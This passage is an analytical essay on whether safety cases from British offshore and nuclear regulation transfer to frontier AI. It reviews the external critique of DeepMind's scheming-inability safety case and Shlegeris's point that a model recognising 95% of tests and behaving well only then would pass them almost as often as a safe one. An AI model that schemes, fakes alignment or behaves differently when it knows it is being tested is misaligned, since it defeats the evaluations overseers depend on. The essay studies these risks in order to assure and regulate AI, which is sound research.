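Writers of technical papers then take their background from earlier summaries, and details can disappear even if no one copies a sentence. Clymer and colleagues, for example, cited the review by Sujan and colleagues without its dates, which was reasonable in the introduction to a paper on another subject. But if ten later papers repeat a claim from one summary, that claim still has only one source.

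### Lessons from the bomb and from past disasters

Safety cases are a small part of what writers on AI take from history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the Cold War. The works fall into four groups: the early control of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

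Writers on AI governance draw different lessons from the same events. The Baruch Plan was an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Some writers treat its failure as a warning against plans that lock in one country's advantage. Others point out that governments seriously discussed it, and use this to justify proposing equally ambitious plans for AI.

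Early works in the review often studied the 1940s, when physicists were worrying about a bomb not yet built. More recent ones tend to study later treaties, inspections and regulation. Hatz thinks this shift reflects how quickly AI has developed, and warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. Butterfield would have recognised the habit of choosing a period to suit present worries, though new problems can also be a good reason to look at different precedents.

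Hatz calls the works on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic", because they suggest that AI regulation can build on "proven frameworks". The works on international control discuss failure more. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference. The Baruch Plan failed publicly, whereas the domestic studies look for blueprints in agencies that still exist, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certified the 737 MAX.

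The review excluded works that made no explicit recommendations for AI, so a scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful might not appear in it. This makes its favourable conclusion about the analogy less surprising. But that conclusion doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson. The review also reports warnings about method, including that history offers no direct way to see what would have happened otherwise, that the nuclear age happened only once, and that the surviving records may be biased.

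Kroll and colleagues tell a much gloomier story, which is hardly whig history because little in it improves. They study disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the fatal overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, and find that people often knew about the risks but their organisations did not act. They believe good practices can reduce risk but never "solve" it.

It is still a usable past. Kroll and colleagues call their cases "salient examples" and use them to argue that AI developers should pay more attention to incentives, communication and organisational culture. They reject the idea that AI is a disaster in itself. Writers who fear a catastrophe from AI often choose the atomic bomb as their precedent instead.

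Studying only disasters also creates a statistical problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 out of 1,000 companies rush their work. Ten companies have a disaster, and nine of those ten were rushing. That looks damning, but the disaster rates are:

- Companies that rush: 9/900 = 1%
- Companies that don't: 1/100 = 1%

Rushing made no difference in this example, and appears in most disasters only because it is common. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely" in information technology, so they need a comparison with companies that had the same faults and no disaster. Their stronger evidence is the detailed research behind individual cases, which can trace how an organisation lost track of a particular warning. Haddon-Cave's account of the Nimrod's hazard H73 is valuable for the same reason.

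### When simplifying does harm

A two-sentence background is usually there to tell readers what a safety case is and that other industries use them, so it would be unfair to judge it as a history. A simplified story can also contain sound advice. For example, looking for major hazards in advance is a good idea, even though the claim that Piper Alpha taught Britain to do so gives the disaster too much credit.

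Simplification becomes harmful when a missing fact would have changed somebody's decision. The British record suggests several ways this could happen:

- A government that thinks the reform consisted of a new document might require safety cases but not pay for more inspectors, although Britain did both.
- One that believes reform needs a disaster might wait for one, although the Robens review began without one.
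- If officials regard specific rules as outdated, they might remove useful ones, such as the requirement for emergency shutdown valves on pipelines.
- Officials who assume that a long-lived regime must be effective might see no need to measure its results.

An extra sentence would often prevent these mistakes. A paper that cites the offshore regime could add, for example, that Britain changed the regulator and greatly increased its staff when it introduced safety cases.

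## What the AI accounts leave out and what that does to their argument

The case for AI safety cases depends mainly on the claim about transfer, that a practice from older industries will also work for frontier AI. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety and law at the University of York, set this claim out as an argument in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*:

1. **Fact.** Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
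2. **Premise.** Those industries offer useful methods that carry over to frontier AI.
3. **Conclusion.** Developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add a condition: if AI researchers don't actually carry over any of the relevant methods, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

The first step is true. Feakins and colleagues also say that the two founding AI papers rely on the claim that safety cases have been used "successfully", but the passages they quote from those papers mention only that safety cases have been used. The difference matters because the evidence that safety cases reduced major accidents is weak.

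The second step is true of some methods. Feakins and colleagues expect hazard logs and careful qualitative reasoning to carry over. They doubt that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, can work on large neural networks.

The third step needs a comparison with other methods, which the argument leaves out. A method can be useful for AI and still be worse than detailed rules or a plain report of the risks.

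The condition is easy to meet as worded. Feakins and colleagues concede that every AI safety case article they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. They mainly object that AI researchers took the definition and the diagrams but much less of the hazard analysis and design work. The condition also covers only methods, whereas much of what older regimes achieved may have come from inspectors and legal duties.

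### AI proposals and the five features of British regimes

For a broader test, the table compares Wilkinson's five features of British safety case regimes with the proposal by Buhl and colleagues, which covers both company policy and regulation.

| Feature | What Buhl and colleagues propose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator writes the safety case | The developer produces it | Kept |
| It covers management as well as machinery | Governance structures and incident plans are possible evidence, but the sample argument is about the model's capabilities | Weakened |
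| Safety-critical parts have performance standards | Risk or capability thresholds, though early cases may use "broad, qualitative objectives" | Weakened |
| The workforce takes part | The process has a developer, a reviewer and a decision-maker, with no wider role for staff | Absent |
| A competent, independent regulator can prohibit the activity | Options run from approval before deployment to a regulator without "any formal powers" to restrict it | Weakened |

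The AI accounts leave out the workforce, and that could matter a good deal. Nimrod aircrew could have immediately corrected one of the errors in their aircraft's safety case, but nobody at their base helped write it. Similarly, engineers at an AI company who use a model every day would know whether people skip the approval steps that a safety case relies on.

The first row is less straightforward than it looks because an offshore operator writes the safety case for a platform it runs itself, while companies other than the developer build products on AI models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The robot maker would benefit from a safety case for the AI model to include in its own. They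 find that frontier AI developers do not currently make such safety cases available.

It is also unclear what an AI developer has that corresponds to a platform. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that safety is seldom a property of a model alone, because it also depends on the software, computing power and procedures around it. They would regulate the company instead, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer could then report at regular intervals, and the law would not have to define when a modified model counts as a new one.

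This approach is in some ways closer to offshore law than a safety case for a single model would be, because an offshore safety case covers how the operator manages the whole installation. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a reason to examine AI companies just as broadly. A developer might use a misaligned model to monitor its own security, which could compromise later models. They do not say how strict the rules should be, but mention nuclear-style licensing and inspection as the most demanding option.

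### The engineers' complaints

Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to AI researchers' focus on deployment. Clymer and colleagues, for example, concentrate on whether a system is safe during a particular "deployment window", though they say their framework could be adapted to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues compare AI systems to aircraft engines, which manufacturers test against bird strikes but make safe mainly through decisions throughout the design process. The equivalent decisions for AI include what information about weapons to leave out of the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

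The complaint is less fair to Buhl and colleagues. They want developers to sketch the safety case during design, use it to choose safeguards, and check after release whether those safeguards worked as well as the safety case assumed. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 also applies to training runs.

Other recent papers draw the same lesson from older industries without relying on safety cases. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites aviation's independent certification and continuing checks on aircraft in service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to independent verification, continuous monitoring and learning from near misses. The failures of Boeing's 737 MAX are a reason not to idealise aviation.

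A second complaint is that some AI safety cases attach evidence to a claim without an argument connecting the two. One template, which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute helped develop, supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. A model's failure on a set of hacking tests does not establish that claim without an explanation of why the tests resemble real attacks and why an attacker with better tools would not get further.

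The third complaint is about hazard analysis. Safety engineers list what could cause harm, remove what they can, reduce the remaining risks and record what is left. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how a known problem, such as a model learning the wrong goal, fits that definition. Such a problem could be a hazard long before it causes a catastrophe, and recording it early could help prevent one.

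They suggest that the ALARP test can help with the most extreme risks, but it is less helpful than they imply. The test compares a safety measure's cost with its benefit, and a simple estimate of the benefit is:

benefit = reduction in probability × size of the harm

If someone treats human extinction as an infinite harm, any measure that reduces its probability has an infinite benefit. No finite cost could then be disproportionate, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. To apply ALARP, the developer needs either a finite value for the harm or a separate rule about which risks nobody may take.

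Feakins and colleagues also rely on a simplified history when they reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion of turning safety arguments into "hard standards". They think safety cases belong to a flexible, goal-setting system, but Britain kept some prescriptive rules, such as the one on emergency shutdown valves, alongside the offshore safety case. Turning well-tested AI safeguards into rules would be consistent with that history.

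Their example also shows how hard it is to write a complete safety case. The main claim in their diagram is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by addressing two dangers: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Controlling these two dangers does not show that there are no others. They present the diagram as an illustration, but a developer that used it as a template would be claiming more than it had shown.

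### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
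- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

If both parts are true, the conclusion follows. Barrett, Bloomfield and others examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They followed Assurance 2.0, which includes a search for defeaters.

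Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then examined the case's scope, modelled the system and worked out ways the system could cause harm. Two members checked the logic of separate branches of the argument and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three countercases against important parts of the argument.

The table compares what safety engineers would expect with what the reviewers found.

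| Expected | Found |
|---|---|
| A clear purpose | Unclear whether the case supported a release decision or was only research |
| A definition of the harm | No threshold for "severe harm" |
| A description of the system | Tests of the language model, which is one of 11 components in the reviewers' own description |
| A description of the setting | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
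| A hazard log | Three sabotage scenarios in prose, with no severity ratings |
| Arguments that link evidence to claims | Evidence attached directly to claims |
| Conditions under which the case expires | A four-month period for immediate successors, with no measurable trigger |

The reviewers also used historical examples to challenge the first part of DeepMind's argument, which assumed that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. In two cases, ordinary checks let through a harmful change that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

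Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example alone is enough to refute the general claim about human oversight, but it does not show how likely a misaligned model would be to cause similar damage.

On the second part, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Other software could give a model useful information about its situation, or combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

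They also doubt that testing alone could ever be enough. They say that for systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of about one in a billion. If that figure applies to each use, and the uses are independent, the number of trials without a failure needed for 95% confidence is:

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion

The trials would also have to resemble real use. This supports the engineers' view that most of the confidence in a system has to come from how developers design and operate it.

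The third countercase concerns the developer. Good test results do not show that it controls later changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering or resists commercial pressure to relax oversight. This gap is serious because companies had neglected suitable controls in all six of the British accidents compared earlier.

The review is limited evidence for its method. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, so this was not an independent trial. Many of the main concerns emerged when the reviewers first read the safety case, before the structured analysis, so their expertise may have mattered as much as the method. DeepMind had also identified several of the defeaters itself, and the reviewers praised the unusual clarity of its argument. If the document was only research, the lack of a hazard log is not a failure of duty.

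The review also shows why a regulator's powers matter. The offshore authority can demand more information before production starts, but the review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case and long after the four-month period had ended. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and they say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. They found the gaps using the borrowed method, but nobody had to fill them before the model's release.

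### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to having researchers argue that a model is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that this would have "bad epistemic effects", making their thinking worse. He expects the effect to be stronger in AI companies because they probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case, and would want to look as safe as possible.

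He would prefer companies to publish risk reports containing the best evidence on both sides. Each report would cover the whole company, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, and outside experts would review it. This gives staff a clearer role than Buhl and colleagues' safety case does, so his alternative is closer to the British regimes on workforce participation.

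Greenblatt also considers the main argument against his proposal, which concerns the burden of proof. Missing evidence is a reason to stop if a company must show that its system is safe, but a reason to continue if critics must show that it is dangerous, and the company may control what evidence exists. He agrees that the burden should fall on developers. But he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that a poor safety case would be enough to prompt strong action. He is willing to include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

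Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt is criticising how AI researchers have used the method. They are right about good practice, but the Nimrod safety case shows that experienced engineering organisations can also start out believing that a system is safe. Nobody in this exchange offers an experiment comparing the two kinds of document.

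Greenblatt's objection is strongest where safety cases are voluntary. An offshore operator cannot start production without an accepted safety case, so a weak argument can delay production. If an AI company can release its model without an accepted safety case, it has less reason to look for weaknesses in its argument.

Risk reports share some of the problems of safety cases, and a company can miss a hazard in either. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, Anthropic's first risk report under the policy runs to 104 pages and informs the decision to release a model but does not automatically determine it. The report leaves out some risks, so the commentary proposes a section on "Risks Not Considered".

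A long safety case can also be less useful to the people it is meant to protect. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now between 400 and 800 pages long, and that very few workers will ever read one. This is an argument for returning safety cases to the people who operate the plant.

AI may further weaken the link between writing a document and understanding a system. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated material can look coherent even when no human properly understands it. They propose that decision-makers write a statement of what they understand, backed by tests of whether they can explain the safety argument, challenge or revise it, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

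### Systems that may work against the test

Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, questions whether safety engineering is the right field to borrow from. Aircraft and reactors are hard to make safe mainly because they have many parts, but engineers can study and test those parts. An AI system may have a fairly simple structure around a model that nobody fully understands. The model, or the people using it, may also try to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris finds information security an imperfect comparison too because, although it deals with adversaries, it is still mostly about managing complexity.

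An example shows why an adversary matters. Earlier, a valve that closed too slowly 10% of the time had a 28% chance of passing twelve tests in a row. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't realise that it is being tested, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. Its chance of failing each test is then:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

An unsafe model that passes each test with 99.5% probability has a 0.995¹² ≈ 94% chance of passing twelve in a row. A safe model would pass all twelve nearly every time, so twelve passes barely distinguish the two models. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, and would not help at all if the unsafe model recognised every test.

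Safety engineers partly agree with Shlegeris. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, cite work on the practical difficulties of combining them, and are surprised by a proposal for a "national security safety case". Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that future models may change their behaviour to pass tests. They expect later safety cases to need evidence from a model's internal workings or its training, although researchers don't yet understand either well enough.

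One reply to Shlegeris is that the difference shows how much work remains. If developers cannot achieve the confidence that people expect of an aircraft, the public should know that before developers release a powerful model. Another reply is that a duty to demonstrate safety could discourage companies from racing each other, whatever happened in older industries. Both are reasonable arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers, but they don't show that existing methods can meet it.

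In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), Greenblatt wrote that no company was likely to secure its models against the most capable states if it had to do so within four years. He also thought it would be hard to gather enough evidence with known methods to rule out scheming. A strict safety case requirement might then effectively ban the most capable systems. Buhl and colleagues accept that consequence, writing that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until an adequate safety case is possible.

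### Arguments that do not need the history

Buhl and colleagues argue mainly from the nature of the AI industry, so much of their case would hold even if their historical paragraph were wrong. The two arguments that depend least on that paragraph are that safety cases are flexible enough for a fast-changing technology and that they use developers' expertise.

They also expect a written argument to expose gaps in reasoning. The DeepMind review gives this some support, because DeepMind had set out its argument clearly enough for outsiders to find the weak steps.

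The history still affects how strong these arguments are. Flexibility makes enforcement less consistent. Hazards Forum describes offshore inspectors reaching different conclusions about the same installation, and operators who ask for clarity sometimes learn that only a court can settle the point. These complaints come from the regulated side, but they suggest that the inconsistency is real.

The argument from expertise also depends on a regulator who can challenge the experts. Ministers used the Atomic Energy Authority's expertise to justify exempting it from licensing in 1959. Buhl and colleagues don't propose such an exemption, and they want governments to build up the capacity to review safety cases. But if governments adopted only their argument about developers' expertise, they could repeat the mistake of 1959.

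### Which omissions change the conclusion

Some of the missing history would only improve the background of an AI paper. Other omissions affect what a government should do.

| What most AI accounts leave out | Effect |
|---|---|
| Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry | Background only, because the AI proposals do not depend on them |
| Nuclear licensing and the chemical safety reports | Corrects the background and gives advocates a better precedent |
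| The weak evidence that safety cases reduced accidents | Lowers confidence in the benefit; Buhl and colleagues do admit this |
| The increase in inspectors and funding after Piper Alpha | Changes the proposal, because a new document alone would copy only part of the reform |
| Neglected equipment on platforms with accepted safety cases | Changes the proposal, because someone must check what companies do after acceptance |
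| The replacement of railway safety cases in 2006 | Weakens the case for this particular document, but not for approval in advance |

Advocates of AI safety cases could have used the history in the second row to answer a common objection to regulating a young technology, that nobody understands it well enough yet. Parliament faced the same difficulty with reactors in 1959 and licensed them anyway, under safety conditions that the minister could change as knowledge improved.

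The nuclear record also offers a precedent for acting before deployment. A government that wanted to review AI systems before a large training run could cite the pre-construction safety reports that followed the Hartlepool dispute, which would be a closer match than an offshore safety case for a platform already built. The comparison would support the claim that early review is workable, though it would not show that early review prevented accidents.
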